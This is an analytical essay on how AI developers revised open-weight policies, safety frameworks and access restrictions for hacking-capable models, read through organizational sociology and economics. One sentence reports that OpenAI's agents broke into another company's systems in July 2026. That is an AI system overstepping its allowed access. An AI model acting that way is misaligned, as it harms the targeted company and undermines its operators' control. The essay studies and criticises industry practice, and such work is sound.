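Among the largest American developers, Meta argued hardest for open weights. But according to The Stack's report on Voicebox, Meta released its first LLaMA language models in February 2023 under a non-commercial research license, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was committing the company to open-source AI.

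Zuckerberg made his fullest case for open models in an open letter in July 2024. He argued that they would spread the benefits of AI more widely and keep a few companies from controlling it. He also thought they would be safer, because more people could examine them. Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, he pointed out, so it lost little by giving them away. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights, but said it hoped to open later models.

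Safety could explain the change, though Meta's plan to open later models fits poorly with this explanation. Meta had withheld Voicebox over the risk of misuse, and a more capable general model might well be more dangerous, depending on what Meta's risk tests of Muse Spark found. But later models are usually more capable, and releasing their weights is irreversible. The plan would make more sense on safety grounds if Meta meant to open only smaller or older models.

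The commercial explanation seems stronger. In its 2024 comments, OpenAI wrote that companies release open weights partly to build their brand, recruit staff and attract outside developers who improve their technology. Those benefits matter most to a company that isn't trying to sell the model. Meta spent heavily in 2025 to rebuild its AI group, and it would have lost more revenue by giving away a competitive model than one few customers would pay for.

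OpenAI was moving in the opposite direction at about the same time. In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology. Fortune (2025) reported that he also admitted DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had reduced OpenAI's lead. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Fortune that value was shifting from models to the applications companies build on them, and that an open model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want its hosted products. OpenAI published open-weight models that August.

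OpenAI changed its position after a strong competitor appeared, although nobody had found in the meantime that open weights were safer than OpenAI had thought. This makes it harder to treat Meta's change in the other direction as mainly a response to danger.

### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks spread with much less dispute. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a government summit in Seoul to publish their own. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to have them. No leading developer seems to have mocked the idea before adopting it, so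 the developers converged without reversing themselves.

Zhu (2026) notes in *Silent Revision* that every framework combines capability thresholds with tests and planned responses. The companies also acted similarly in some respects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse in 2025.

The thresholds were hard to compare. OpenAI's first framework rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas of risk, and the company promised not to deploy a model unless safeguards brought its risk down to Medium. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was a model's ability to speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 pace. Anthropic repeated its full tests after a fourfold increase in a model's "effective compute", which combines computing power with better training methods, or after six months of other improvements.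 The Korean company Naver aimed to test every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Elon Musk's xAI required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on one test.

Two companies could restrict similar models under different rules, and a model could cross a threshold at one company without crossing the nearest equivalent at another. The four numerical standards at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Naver and xAI have since disappeared from the companies' frameworks. Some of the replacements may be just as demanding. For instance, Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. But outsiders can check a numerical standard, such as a fourfold increase, more easily than a promise to use good judgment.

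### Converging on weaker commitments

Competitors can also become more alike by promising less. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision for cases where another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the text. OpenAI said it "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it required, reasoning that such a release would make the world more dangerous and its own safeguards less beneficial.

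OpenAI attached conditions to this adjustment. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI wrote that this last condition was meant to prevent "a race to the bottom on safety".

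The reasoning is defensible. If anyone can already get a dangerous ability from a careless company, a careful company prevents less harm by withholding it and also loses customers. But the rule can let the least careful developer determine how far the others can lower their protections. Suppose OpenAI requires 10 units of protection and a rival releases a similar model with 4. OpenAI, like any other company with the same rule, may then go down to 5, still above the rival, if it meets the other conditions. The conditions about overall risk are supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

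Google DeepMind and Anthropic adopted provisions with a similar logic. According to Zhu, the third version of DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a new model became too capable for the company's security measures. In 2026 it replaced that promise with a commitment to delay development if it has a significant lead, and only while it believes the lead lasts. Anthropic said it wanted commitments it could realistically keep on its own, and that the industry would have to address some risks together.

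All three companies have therefore made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. Each of these rules permits a company to loosen its safeguards, but adopting one doesn't show that the company has used it.

Zhu mainly studied how openly developers revise their frameworks. He collected every public version he could retrieve from 12 developers and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from the seven that had published more than one. He followed 710 commitments through these revisions and counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, how binding it was or what a test result would trigger. He then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

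Developers published accounts of eight of the 12 revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Readers of the accounts could not identify 64% of the changes under Zhu's strict standard, which requires an account to make clear what changed and in which direction. Under a lenient standard, which only requires an account to mention the kind of commitment affected, they could not identify 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no accounts of them.

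Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The revisions also added 173 new commitments, which that figure leaves out. If each counts as a strengthening, the weakened share falls to just under half. Under the strict standard, 70% of the weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the difference nearly vanishes. Zhu thinks the gap fits decoupling, in which an organization displays a formal policy that its practice does not match, but he does not claim that anyone hid changes deliberately.

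Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, but made the final decisions himself. No other person coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from his on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% figure is less certain than the finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them.

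Developers publicly disclosed some of the most important weakenings. OpenAI listed its provision about rivals in its changelog, and Anthropic wrote at length about giving up the unilateral pause. Meta announced in its 2026 revision that it had changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new rule still requires safeguards that reduce the risk to a moderate level. It suits a company that hosts its models, because people who download a model can remove many of the safeguards. Meta made Muse Spark a closed model in the same year.

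A shared standard can also lead a company to weaken a stricter promise. Microsoft had committed to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. It later changed this to at least every 12 months and described the change as aligning with regulatory obligations.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers a more worrying interpretation of such revisions. In normalization of deviance, people break a safety norm, see no disaster, and gradually come to treat the new practice as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe flight made the damage seem more acceptable.

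Barkett and colleagues compare the Challenger disaster with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They identify four common causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, organizational structures that keep warnings from the people in charge, and regulators who lose their independence. They argue that AI companies have all four. Their paper is a conceptual argument with no measurements of AI companies, and they admit they "cannot offer a smoking gun". Companies could also make the same revisions because they are learning which of their early rules were unworkable.

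They propose a test based on timing. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new information about safety, and if they are normalizing deviance, the revisions should follow competitors' moves. Zhu measured the direction of the changes but did not compare their dates with rivals' releases, so nobody has yet run this test on his data. For a few of the changes, the developers' own wording is enough to show a link to competitors. OpenAI's provision takes effect when a competitor releases a dangerous system, and Anthropic's promise to delay lapses when a competitor catches up.

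## Why do organizations adopt practices they doubt?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety rules take competitors into account, but companies also follow rivals without such rules, sometimes when their own staff think the practice is mistaken. Sociologists have studied this imitation in hospitals, schools and city governments since the 1970s, and economists have modeled it among investors. Some of their theories fit the AI labs much better than others.

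### Three pressures toward similarity

Max Weber, a founder of sociology, thought that competition pushed organizations to become bureaucratic because bureaucracy was efficient. In *The iron cage revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983, reprinted in 2000) argued that the pressure now comes mostly from the state and the professions. They studied organizational fields, meaning the producers, suppliers, customers and regulators that regularly deal with one another in one area of life. Once a field has formed, they wrote, "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them". Managers trying to improve their organizations look at the same few examples and hire the same kinds of experts, so their separate reforms produce similar results. DiMaggio and Powell called this process isomorphism and divided it into three types.

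In coercive isomorphism, an organization conforms because others have power over it. A government can require a practice by law, and a parent company can make a subsidiary adopt its accounting methods. DiMaggio and Powell expected this pressure to be strong where an organization relies on a single source of money or supplies, and where a whole field often deals with the state.

In mimetic isomorphism, managers who don't know what works copy an organization that seems successful or respected. That organization may not know that anyone is copying it. Copying should be most common when nobody is sure which methods produce which results, or when an organization's goals are vague. It should also happen faster when there are few organizations to copy.

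Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People who trained in the same places, belong to the same associations and move between the same employers share an idea of competent work and take it to each new job. DiMaggio and Powell expected this to matter most where employers hire by academic credentials and managers are active in professional bodies.

Governments are the obvious source of coercion for AI labs, but a lab can also face pressure from a company it depends on. Google has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so under the theory Anthropic should become more like Google. But Anthropic moved first on access restrictions. Commercial dependence doesn't seem to have determined who followed whom here, though one case can't refute the theory.

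Conditions strongly favored mimicry. In April nobody knew whether a limited release would prevent attacks, and a lab looking for a recent example could find only OpenAI's pilot and Project Glasswing. The labs' goals are also vague, and a company that wants to earn money, avoid disaster and benefit humanity can't easily tell whether a restriction has succeeded. Copying would be unsurprising under these conditions, but they don't show that it happened. The best direct evidence is still AI21's 2019 remark about the size of its text generator, and none of the three leading labs has been as explicit about its 2026 program.

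There is more evidence of contact through professional networks. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Jan Leike, a safety researcher, worked at DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini, the first author of Anthropic's technical report on Mythos, came from Google DeepMind in 2025. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on common safety practices.

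Outside evaluators that advise several companies can also spread a practice among them without any company studying a rival. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Britain's AI Security Institute have each examined models from more than one leading lab. In its 2023 safety framework, Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with important ideas.

All this shows that ideas could easily travel between the labs, but not that the idea of a trusted access program spread this way. Evidence for that would have to be more specific, such as an account of an engineer who designed identity checks at one company and proposed them at the next. No such account seems to be public. It is also hard to tell a shared professional norm from a shared judgment. Security researchers at three companies may all favor giving defenders a head start because their profession taught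 them to, or because they have each seen what happens when attackers get a tool first.

### Adopting a policy for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977) had already suggested how an organization can adopt a practice and carry on much as before. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argued that many formal structures exist because people regard them as rational and proper. They called these beliefs myths, meaning that people accept them without checking whether they are true. An organization that adopts the approved structure gains legitimacy, which brings it resources and makes it more likely to survive.

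The approved structure may interfere with the work. Meyer and Rowan thought organizations deal with this by decoupling formal policy from actual practice. Decoupled organizations also tend to avoid close inspection, which might reveal the gap. In one of their examples, an employer must send a sick worker to a doctor who follows accepted procedures, and whether the treatment works matters less.

Decoupling is an attractive theory for the AI case because a chief executive who thinks a restriction is overblown can announce it anyway, get credit for responsibility and lose very little. If labs had done this with their trusted access programs, we would expect the vetting to be a formality that almost every applicant passed.

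Project Glasswing is a poor example of a restriction adopted only for appearance, because organizations that Anthropic had left out lobbied to join, so the restriction was affecting what they could do. OpenAI's program is a more plausible example because the public could still buy GPT-5.5 with filters, so the company gave up less. Settling the matter would require knowing how many applicants each company has turned down, how many approved accounts it has closed, and how often its monitoring has caught misuse. The companies have mostly announced how many organizations they admitted, which is nearly useless for judging strictness.

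Labs can probably decouple safety frameworks from what they actually do more easily than they can access restrictions. A customer whom a lab turns away knows at once and can complain to a journalist. But when a lab promises to run a certain test before releasing a future model, outsiders usually can't see whether it ran the test properly. Zhu raised the possibility that safety frameworks are decoupled from practice, but he compared documents and did not measure how the companies behaved.

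### What cities and hospitals did

If organizations adopt a practice because it solves their problems, the ones with the worst problems should adopt it first. If they adopt it because it has become respectable, the severity of their problems should predict adoption only weakly. *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (Tolbert and Zucker, 1983) used this reasoning to study civil service reform in 167 American cities between 1880 and 1935.

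Before civil service reform, politicians in most cities gave jobs to their supporters and could fire employees who supported their opponents. Civil service rules required cities to hire on merit, often by examination, and protected employees from being fired for political reasons. The reform spread quickly in the few states that required cities to adopt it, including New York and Massachusetts, and slowly elsewhere. For cities in the other states, Tolbert and Zucker checked which characteristics predicted adoption in each period.

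Until about 1915, a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt civil service rules. Larger cities and those with a larger middle class tended to adopt them first, which suggests that the rules addressed a problem these cities had. After about 1915, these characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the later cities adopted the rules because people had come to see them as something a properly run city should have.

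This is an argument by elimination, and it depends on having measured the right needs. A late adopter may have had a practical reason that wasn't in the data. In 1932, for example, firefighters in Salem, Oregon, dropped leaflets across the city in support of a civil service ordinance. They wanted secure jobs, and a council that gave in to them would have been responding to local pressure rather than fashion.

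*Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* (Ruhil, 2003) puts more weight on local politics. Ruhil studied 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 using duration analysis, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance that a city that hasn't yet reformed will do so. He found that state and city factors largely determined when and where reform occurred. The state factors were whether cities had home rule (the power to run their own affairs) and whether the state itself had a merit system. The city factors included at-large elections, the length of officials' terms, population, region and the share of foreign-born residents. These findings make it seem less likely that later adopters were just following fashion, though they don't contradict Tolbert and Zucker, because a factor can matter over the forty years as a whole and still fade toward the end.

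*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) avoided some of this difficulty by examining what hospitals adopted as well as when. It combined survey and archival data on more than 2,700 US hospitals that could have introduced total quality management, a set of methods for reducing errors and continually improving how an organization works. The study found that early adopters customized the methods to become more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by taking up the standard version.

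Westphal and colleagues also looked at each hospital's connections to others. According to *Customization or conformity?*, AcaWiki's summary of the paper, they expected that having many allies already using the methods would make an early adopter conform less to the standard version and a late adopter conform more. This makes sense if allies first share practical advice about what to change, and later become peers a hospital doesn't want to look odd in front of. The researchers also expected conformity to go with more legitimacy and less efficiency. According to AcaWiki, the results strongly supported the framework.

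The hospital study is still correlational. Well-managed hospitals may both adopt a method early and know how to adapt it, in which case good management would explain the efficiency gains. The study's design is still the more useful one for studying AI labs, because applying it means comparing the details of their programs.

By this standard, all three labs look like early adopters. OpenAI was dealing with a problem it had created, since its filters interrupted legitimate security work. Anthropic designed Glasswing around the software that many other systems depend on. Google had inside knowledge of Glasswing and could have copied it, but it put governments first and admitted far more organizations, much like a hospital that learned from an ally and then built something different.

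Anthropic's October tiers resemble OpenAI's, which might be a result of conformity. It might equally be that any company that wants to serve far more organizations than it can interview ends up with similar tiers.

Three companies acting within eight months can't support a statistical test of this kind. Later adopters would provide more evidence. If several smaller developers started vetting users for models no better at hacking than ones anybody can download, the models' risks would explain very little of that decision, and the wish to look like a responsible lab would explain a lot. On Tolbert and Zucker's account, a model's measured hacking skill should predict restriction among the first labs but not among later ones.

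Safety frameworks have already spread further than access restrictions, and the pattern there is mixed. The frameworks share a basic form, but Naver and xAI, which adopted them after Anthropic and OpenAI, included unusual numbers of their own, even though late adopters are expected to copy earlier ones. The companies later dropped those numbers and their documents became more alike, but new laws arrived in the same period and could also explain the change.

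### When rivals' choices outweigh a lab's own test

Copying can be rational. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. At some point the earlier choices may outweigh any single person's evidence. This starts an information cascade, in which everyone makes the same choice whatever their own evidence suggests.

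Suppose several labs have models with similar hacking skills. Before any testing, the models are equally likely to be all safe or all dangerous enough to restrict. Each lab runs a private test that is right 70% of the time. The labs decide in turn whether to restrict access, and a lab whose evidence is exactly balanced follows its own test.

Lab A has only its own test to rely on. The test indicates danger, so A restricts access. Lab B can infer A's result from that decision. If B's test also indicates danger, B restricts access too. If B's test indicates that the models are safe, the two results cancel out, and B follows its own test and releases its model. Either way, other labs can infer B's result from its decision.

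Now suppose that A and B both restricted, and that Lab C's test indicates safety. C knows of two results for danger and one for safety. Each danger result multiplies the odds of danger by 0.7/0.3, and each safe result divides them by the same amount:

(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3

The odds of danger are 7 to 3, so C puts the probability of danger at 70% and restricts access even though its own test indicated safety. If its test had indicated danger, the probability would have been about 93%, and C would still have restricted access.

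Because C would restrict its model whatever its test showed, nobody can learn the test's result from its decision. Lab D is therefore in the same position and also restricts whatever its own test shows, as does every lab after it. If ten labs restrict their models this way, their decisions reflect the results of only two tests, though an observer may think that all ten labs found danger.

Suppose the models are actually safe. The first two tests both wrongly indicate danger with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which starts a mistaken cascade of restrictions. They both correctly indicate safety with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which starts a correct cascade of releases. Otherwise they disagree and cancel out, and the next two labs begin again from even odds. Eventually a pair of labs will agree, and the chance that they agree on the wrong answer is

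0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16

or about 16%. The example is symmetrical, so if the models are dangerous there is also a 16% chance that all the later labs release them.

A lab that relied only on its own test would be wrong 30% of the time, so following others helps at first. It stops helping once a cascade has begun, because later labs add no new evidence. If every lab published its test result, later labs could keep adding to the shared evidence. The table gives the chance that a lab wrongly restricts a safe model in each case.

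| Lab's place in the order | It sees only earlier decisions | It sees all earlier test results |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 30% |
| 3rd | 22% | 22% |
| 5th | 18% | 16% |
| 11th | 16% | 8% |
| 21st | 16% | 3% |

Publishing test results makes no difference to the third lab, because in this simplified example it can infer the first two results from the decisions. Later labs benefit, because correct results can eventually outnumber two that were wrong by chance. Real labs would probably benefit sooner, because a published test can show how strong the evidence was, which a company's announcement that it has restricted its model doesn't.

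One published result can also end a cascade. If an outside evaluator with an equally good test had reported that the models were safe before C decided, C would have known of two results on each side and followed its own test. Bikhchandani and colleagues stressed that cascades are fragile. Everyone in a long cascade may be acting on weak evidence, so a little new evidence can change the outcome.

The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If three labs rely on the same outside evaluator, or on the same set of practice tasks, three results indicating danger may be a single result counted three times. The probability of danger would then be 70% instead of 93%. Shared evaluators make agreement among the labs more likely but less informative.

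The cascade model also assumes that a lab considers releasing a dangerous model and restricting a safe one equally bad. If a lab instead considers the first mistake nine times as bad, it should restrict whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10%. Lab A puts that probability at 30% even after its test indicates safety, so it and all the other labs would restrict regardless of their test results. To an outsider this would look just like a cascade, although no lab had paid any attention to another.

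A cascade requires at least one lab to have restricted access even though its own tests suggested its model was safe, and there is no known case of this in 2026. OpenAI started its program before Anthropic announced anything. Anthropic also published much of its evidence along with its decision, so rivals had more information than the restriction alone. Google could even use Mythos Preview.

The developers who held back models after GPT-2 in 2019 are better candidates for a cascade, since they had much less evidence about misuse. Connor Leahy, who changed his mind about releasing his copy of GPT-2, doesn't quite qualify because he had heard other researchers' reasons. In a strict cascade, people see only one another's choices.

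### Following the others to avoid blame

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who want others to think well of their judgment, as well as to make the right decision. Some have good judgment and some don't, and outsiders can't tell which. Good managers tend to reach the same conclusion because they pick up on the same facts, while poor ones react to noise. A manager therefore looks competent if he makes the same choice as the others, and looks as if he has misread the situation if he doesn't.

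A lab can improve its reputation by copying a rival's restrictions, even if it thinks the rival is wrong. Suppose half of all labs judge danger perfectly and the other half guess at random. Lab A has restricted its model. The public assumes that each lab acts on its own judgment and never finds out who was right. If Lab B is a good judge, it will agree with A 75% of the time, because it will always agree if A is also good and half the time if A isn't. If B is a poor judge, it will agree with A 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, agreeing with A raises the public's estimate that B is a good judge from 50% to 60%, and disagreeing lowers it to 33%.

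An organization is also blamed less for a mistake that others made too, because even good judges can be unlucky at the same time. Scharfstein and Stein quoted the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

This theory explains a doubtful adopter better than the cascade does. In a cascade, C counts the other labs' decisions and comes to believe that the models are probably dangerous. A manager who follows the herd to protect a reputation may still privately think that everybody is overreacting.

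The remedy depends on why a lab adopts a restriction it doubts. A lab in an information cascade, which copies other labs because it assumes they have better evidence, wants to be right and would welcome their results. A lab worried about its image has a reason to withhold any of its own results that make it look out of step, so voluntary publication would help less and results from an independent evaluator would be more useful.

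OpenAI had a motive of this kind in May 2026. If it had released GPT-5.5-Cyber to everyone a month after Anthropic warned of severe consequences, and criminals had used the model in a major attack, OpenAI would have taken the blame alone. Limiting access to defenders of critical infrastructure, much as Anthropic had done, protected it from that blame.

Reputational herding may have influenced how narrow the first group of GPT-5.5-Cyber users was, but it is a poor explanation of why OpenAI restricted the model at all. OpenAI was already selling the public nearly the same ability, with filters, which a company mainly afraid of differing from its rivals would be unlikely to do. Altman had also conceded that some of the safety concerns about Mythos were real, so we don't need to assume he privately thought GPT-5.5-Cyber was harmless when he restricted it.

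Google's 13-day delay with Gemini 4 Argon is harder to interpret. A careful engineering team would wait while adjusting safeguards, but so would a lab that wanted an easy way to avoid looking like the only careless one. Researchers could distinguish these motives by reading internal messages or by examining how a lab behaves where rivals and journalists can't see it, such as how freely it lets its own employees use an unrestricted model.

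### Alike without copying

These theories are easy to overuse, and organizational sociologists have accused one another of doing so. In *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge*, Mizruchi and Fein (1999) examined how researchers in leading journals had used DiMaggio and Powell's article. The researchers had paid far more attention to mimicry than to coercion or professional norms, although the original article gave all three similar weight.

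Mizruchi and Fein object partly to how researchers measure imitation. Researchers typically count how many organizations in a field have adopted a practice, find that the others become more likely to adopt it as that number rises, and call this imitation. But the same pattern would appear if a powerful customer were pressing all of them to adopt the practice, or if their managers had all learned it in the same courses. Mizruchi and Fein thought that American researchers preferred imitation as an explanation because it let them explain conformity without discussing power.

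News coverage of AI also tends to present similarity as imitation. A government request, or advice from an evaluator that both companies use, could equally explain why Google's rollout resembled Anthropic's. But when a reporter writes that one rollout "mirrored" the other, readers will naturally suppose that Google was imitating a rival.

Heugens and Lander (2009), in *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)*, examined the disputes over this theory with a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 144 earlier studies. Coercive, mimetic and normative pressures all made organizations more alike, but the effects were modest, which leaves organizations plenty of room to make their own decisions. Organizations that conformed also tended to perform better, in substance as well as in reputation.

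That last finding seems to conflict with the hospital study, in which conformity was supposed to reduce efficiency. Quality management may be unusual in that it works best when a hospital adapts it. Other practices may have a standard version because that version works well. A lab that adopted a rival's access program purely to look responsible could still stop some attacks with it.

The more basic objection is that similar problems can produce similar solutions without any influence. The three labs all sell hosted models whose filters get in the way of legitimate security work, which is enough to give each of them a reason to check who its users are. Once a company has done that, it will probably want to give more access to the people it has checked most thoroughly. A lab could therefore design most of a trusted access program without knowing that any other company has one.

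A teacher who suspects cheating looks for shared mistakes and oddities, because two students who both give the right answer may both know it. The equivalent evidence of copying between AI labs would be shared features of their access restrictions that do nothing useful, or that suit one company's situation and make no sense at the other.

Rival programs share few arbitrary features so far. Identity checks, monitoring and limits on resale all have an obvious purpose, so their presence in several programs is little evidence of copying. Details that a company could settle in different ways, such as how it vets applicants, often differ. Anthropic's choice of three tiers in October comes closest to an arbitrary feature that matches a rival's, but having three tiers is very common.

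## What do reputation and profit explain?

An AI company can lose business when a rival's model causes harm. If criminals used one lab's model to shut down a hospital, many customers and legislators would blame AI companies in general, including the careful ones. Each lab therefore has a financial reason to care how its competitors behave, and perhaps to adopt the same precautions.

### A reputation that competitors share

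In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied what they call a reputation commons, a reputation shared by a whole industry that one member's accident can damage. The term compares reputation to shared resources such as fisheries, which each user is tempted to overuse because most of the harm falls on others. Companies share a reputation in this way when outsiders can't judge them separately. In earlier research they cite, when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more stock-market value than the company making the recall.

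In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In the industry's own polls, people who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

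In October 1989 the main US trade association for chemical companies created the Responsible Care program and required all its members to join. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as telling neighbors about a plant's risks. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. By the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for falling short, and one of its board members described its approach as gentle, with no tough enforcement behind it.

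King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic release reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals more heavily the lower the threshold for reporting a spill as an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

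Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between firms, but the adjusted test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace.

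The companies that joined also tended to pollute more than others of their size and type. They may have joined to protect themselves, since a company that causes an accident can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox also considered whether members only appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more fully.

Barnett and King asked whether the program at least protected the industry's reputation. They examined 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. For each firm, they estimated how its shares would normally have moved with the market, then added up the differences between actual and expected returns over the five days after the accident. If the shares were expected to rise by 1% but fell by 0.5%, the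 accident's apparent effect was a loss of 1.5%.

Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care it cost them about 1.1%, and afterward the loss was negligible. The loss shrank because accidents at member companies did less harm to other firms. Members were no better protected from other firms' accidents than non-members were.

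The estimate for the years before Bhopal is shaky because only about 4% of the data come from that period. Barnett and King also checked whether the change happened because people stopped thinking about Bhopal during the 1990s, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain it. They think the program worked through plant tours, advertising and quick explanations after accidents, though they did not measure how much each company communicated.

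So Responsible Care seems to have calmed investors without making its members cut pollution any faster. King and Lenox measured only emissions, and members may have become safer in other ways. But their results show why an industry's reputation is a poor guide to its conduct. They concluded that such a program probably needs well-informed outsiders who can punish members. By 2002 the chemical industry had added a security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

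### Do AI labs share a reputation?

Nash, who surveyed environmental codes, writes that trade associations have imposed them on their members only in industries that the public and the government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. AI would be such an industry. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, a point similar to the one Anderson made about Bhopal.

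The theory fits the access restrictions less well. Chemical companies wrote their program nearly five years after a disaster, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their models before any comparable AI accident. They may have anticipated one, but in that case the danger explains the restrictions at least as well as a shared reputation does. The labs also acted separately. A lab that protects a shared reputation bears the whole burden of its restriction and gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to wait for another lab to act first.

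Companies with the most to lose may act anyway. King and Lenox found that larger, better-known firms that did most of their business in chemicals were more likely to join Responsible Care. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI, while Google can rely on its huge advertising business. Google was the last of the three to restrict access. That order fits the theory, though three companies are far too few to test it.

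The labs' shared reputation might explain the criticism better than the restrictions. When Anthropic warned that models like Mythos could cause severe harm, it gave people a reason to fear OpenAI's products too. A rival that wanted customers to feel comfortable with AI would have had a motive to call the warning exaggerated, whether or not it was. No one at OpenAI has publicly given this reason.

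### Restriction as marketing

Three days after the announcement, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that some analysts were calling the limited releases hype. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic on X of using fear to obtain regulation that would favor it. His complaint was about lobbying, but the same fear could also help sell a product.

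There is a good case for the charge that restricting access serves the labs' reputation and profit. Anthropic said publicly that its model could break into almost anything. This was effective advertising, as organizations then spent two months lobbying for access. Partners could try the model on free credits and then pay a high price for it. AFP reported that Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public on June 1, a day before it expanded Glasswing. According to Axios, selective access gave both Anthropic and OpenAI "the best of both worlds", because they could keep dangerous skills from criminals and still earn money from them while considering a stock-market listing.

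Restricting access to a model can also raise a lab's status. If labs release their strongest models in phases, starting with governments and banks, a lab that releases its new model to everyone on the first day seems to admit that the model isn't powerful enough to worry about. A lab might then stage a release partly to show that it is among the leaders.

Withholding a model is, by itself, a weak signal that the model is dangerous. A costly action reveals quality only if it would cost a weaker company more, as a long warranty costs the maker of unreliable cars more than the maker of reliable ones. Withholding a model costs a weaker lab less, because a mediocre model would have brought in few sales anyway. Sensible buyers would want to see what the model had done before believing it was dangerous.

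Anthropic's partners provided some of that evidence. By late May they had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious security weaknesses, and companies that tested the model backed up Anthropic's account of its abilities, according to AFP. The partners weren't neutral, since they presumably wanted to keep their privileged access. But several compete with Anthropic or sell their own security products, and would have gained little by flattering it.

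Some of what Mythos did was less exclusive than it sounded. Nolan describes tests by the security firm AISLE, which found that freely downloadable models could also have detected several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. But AISLE had first picked out the code containing the flaws, and finding those few lines among millions is most of the work. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic overstated its lead than that it invented the danger.

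The usual reply to the marketing charge is that Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing, for nine weeks, to sell its best model to most of the people who wanted it. How much it gave up depends on how many more customers it could have served. In April OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told her staff that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not acquiring enough computing power. Dresser was not impartial, but if she was right, Anthropic could not have run an expensive new model for everybody anyway, and it gave up less revenue than its defenders suppose.

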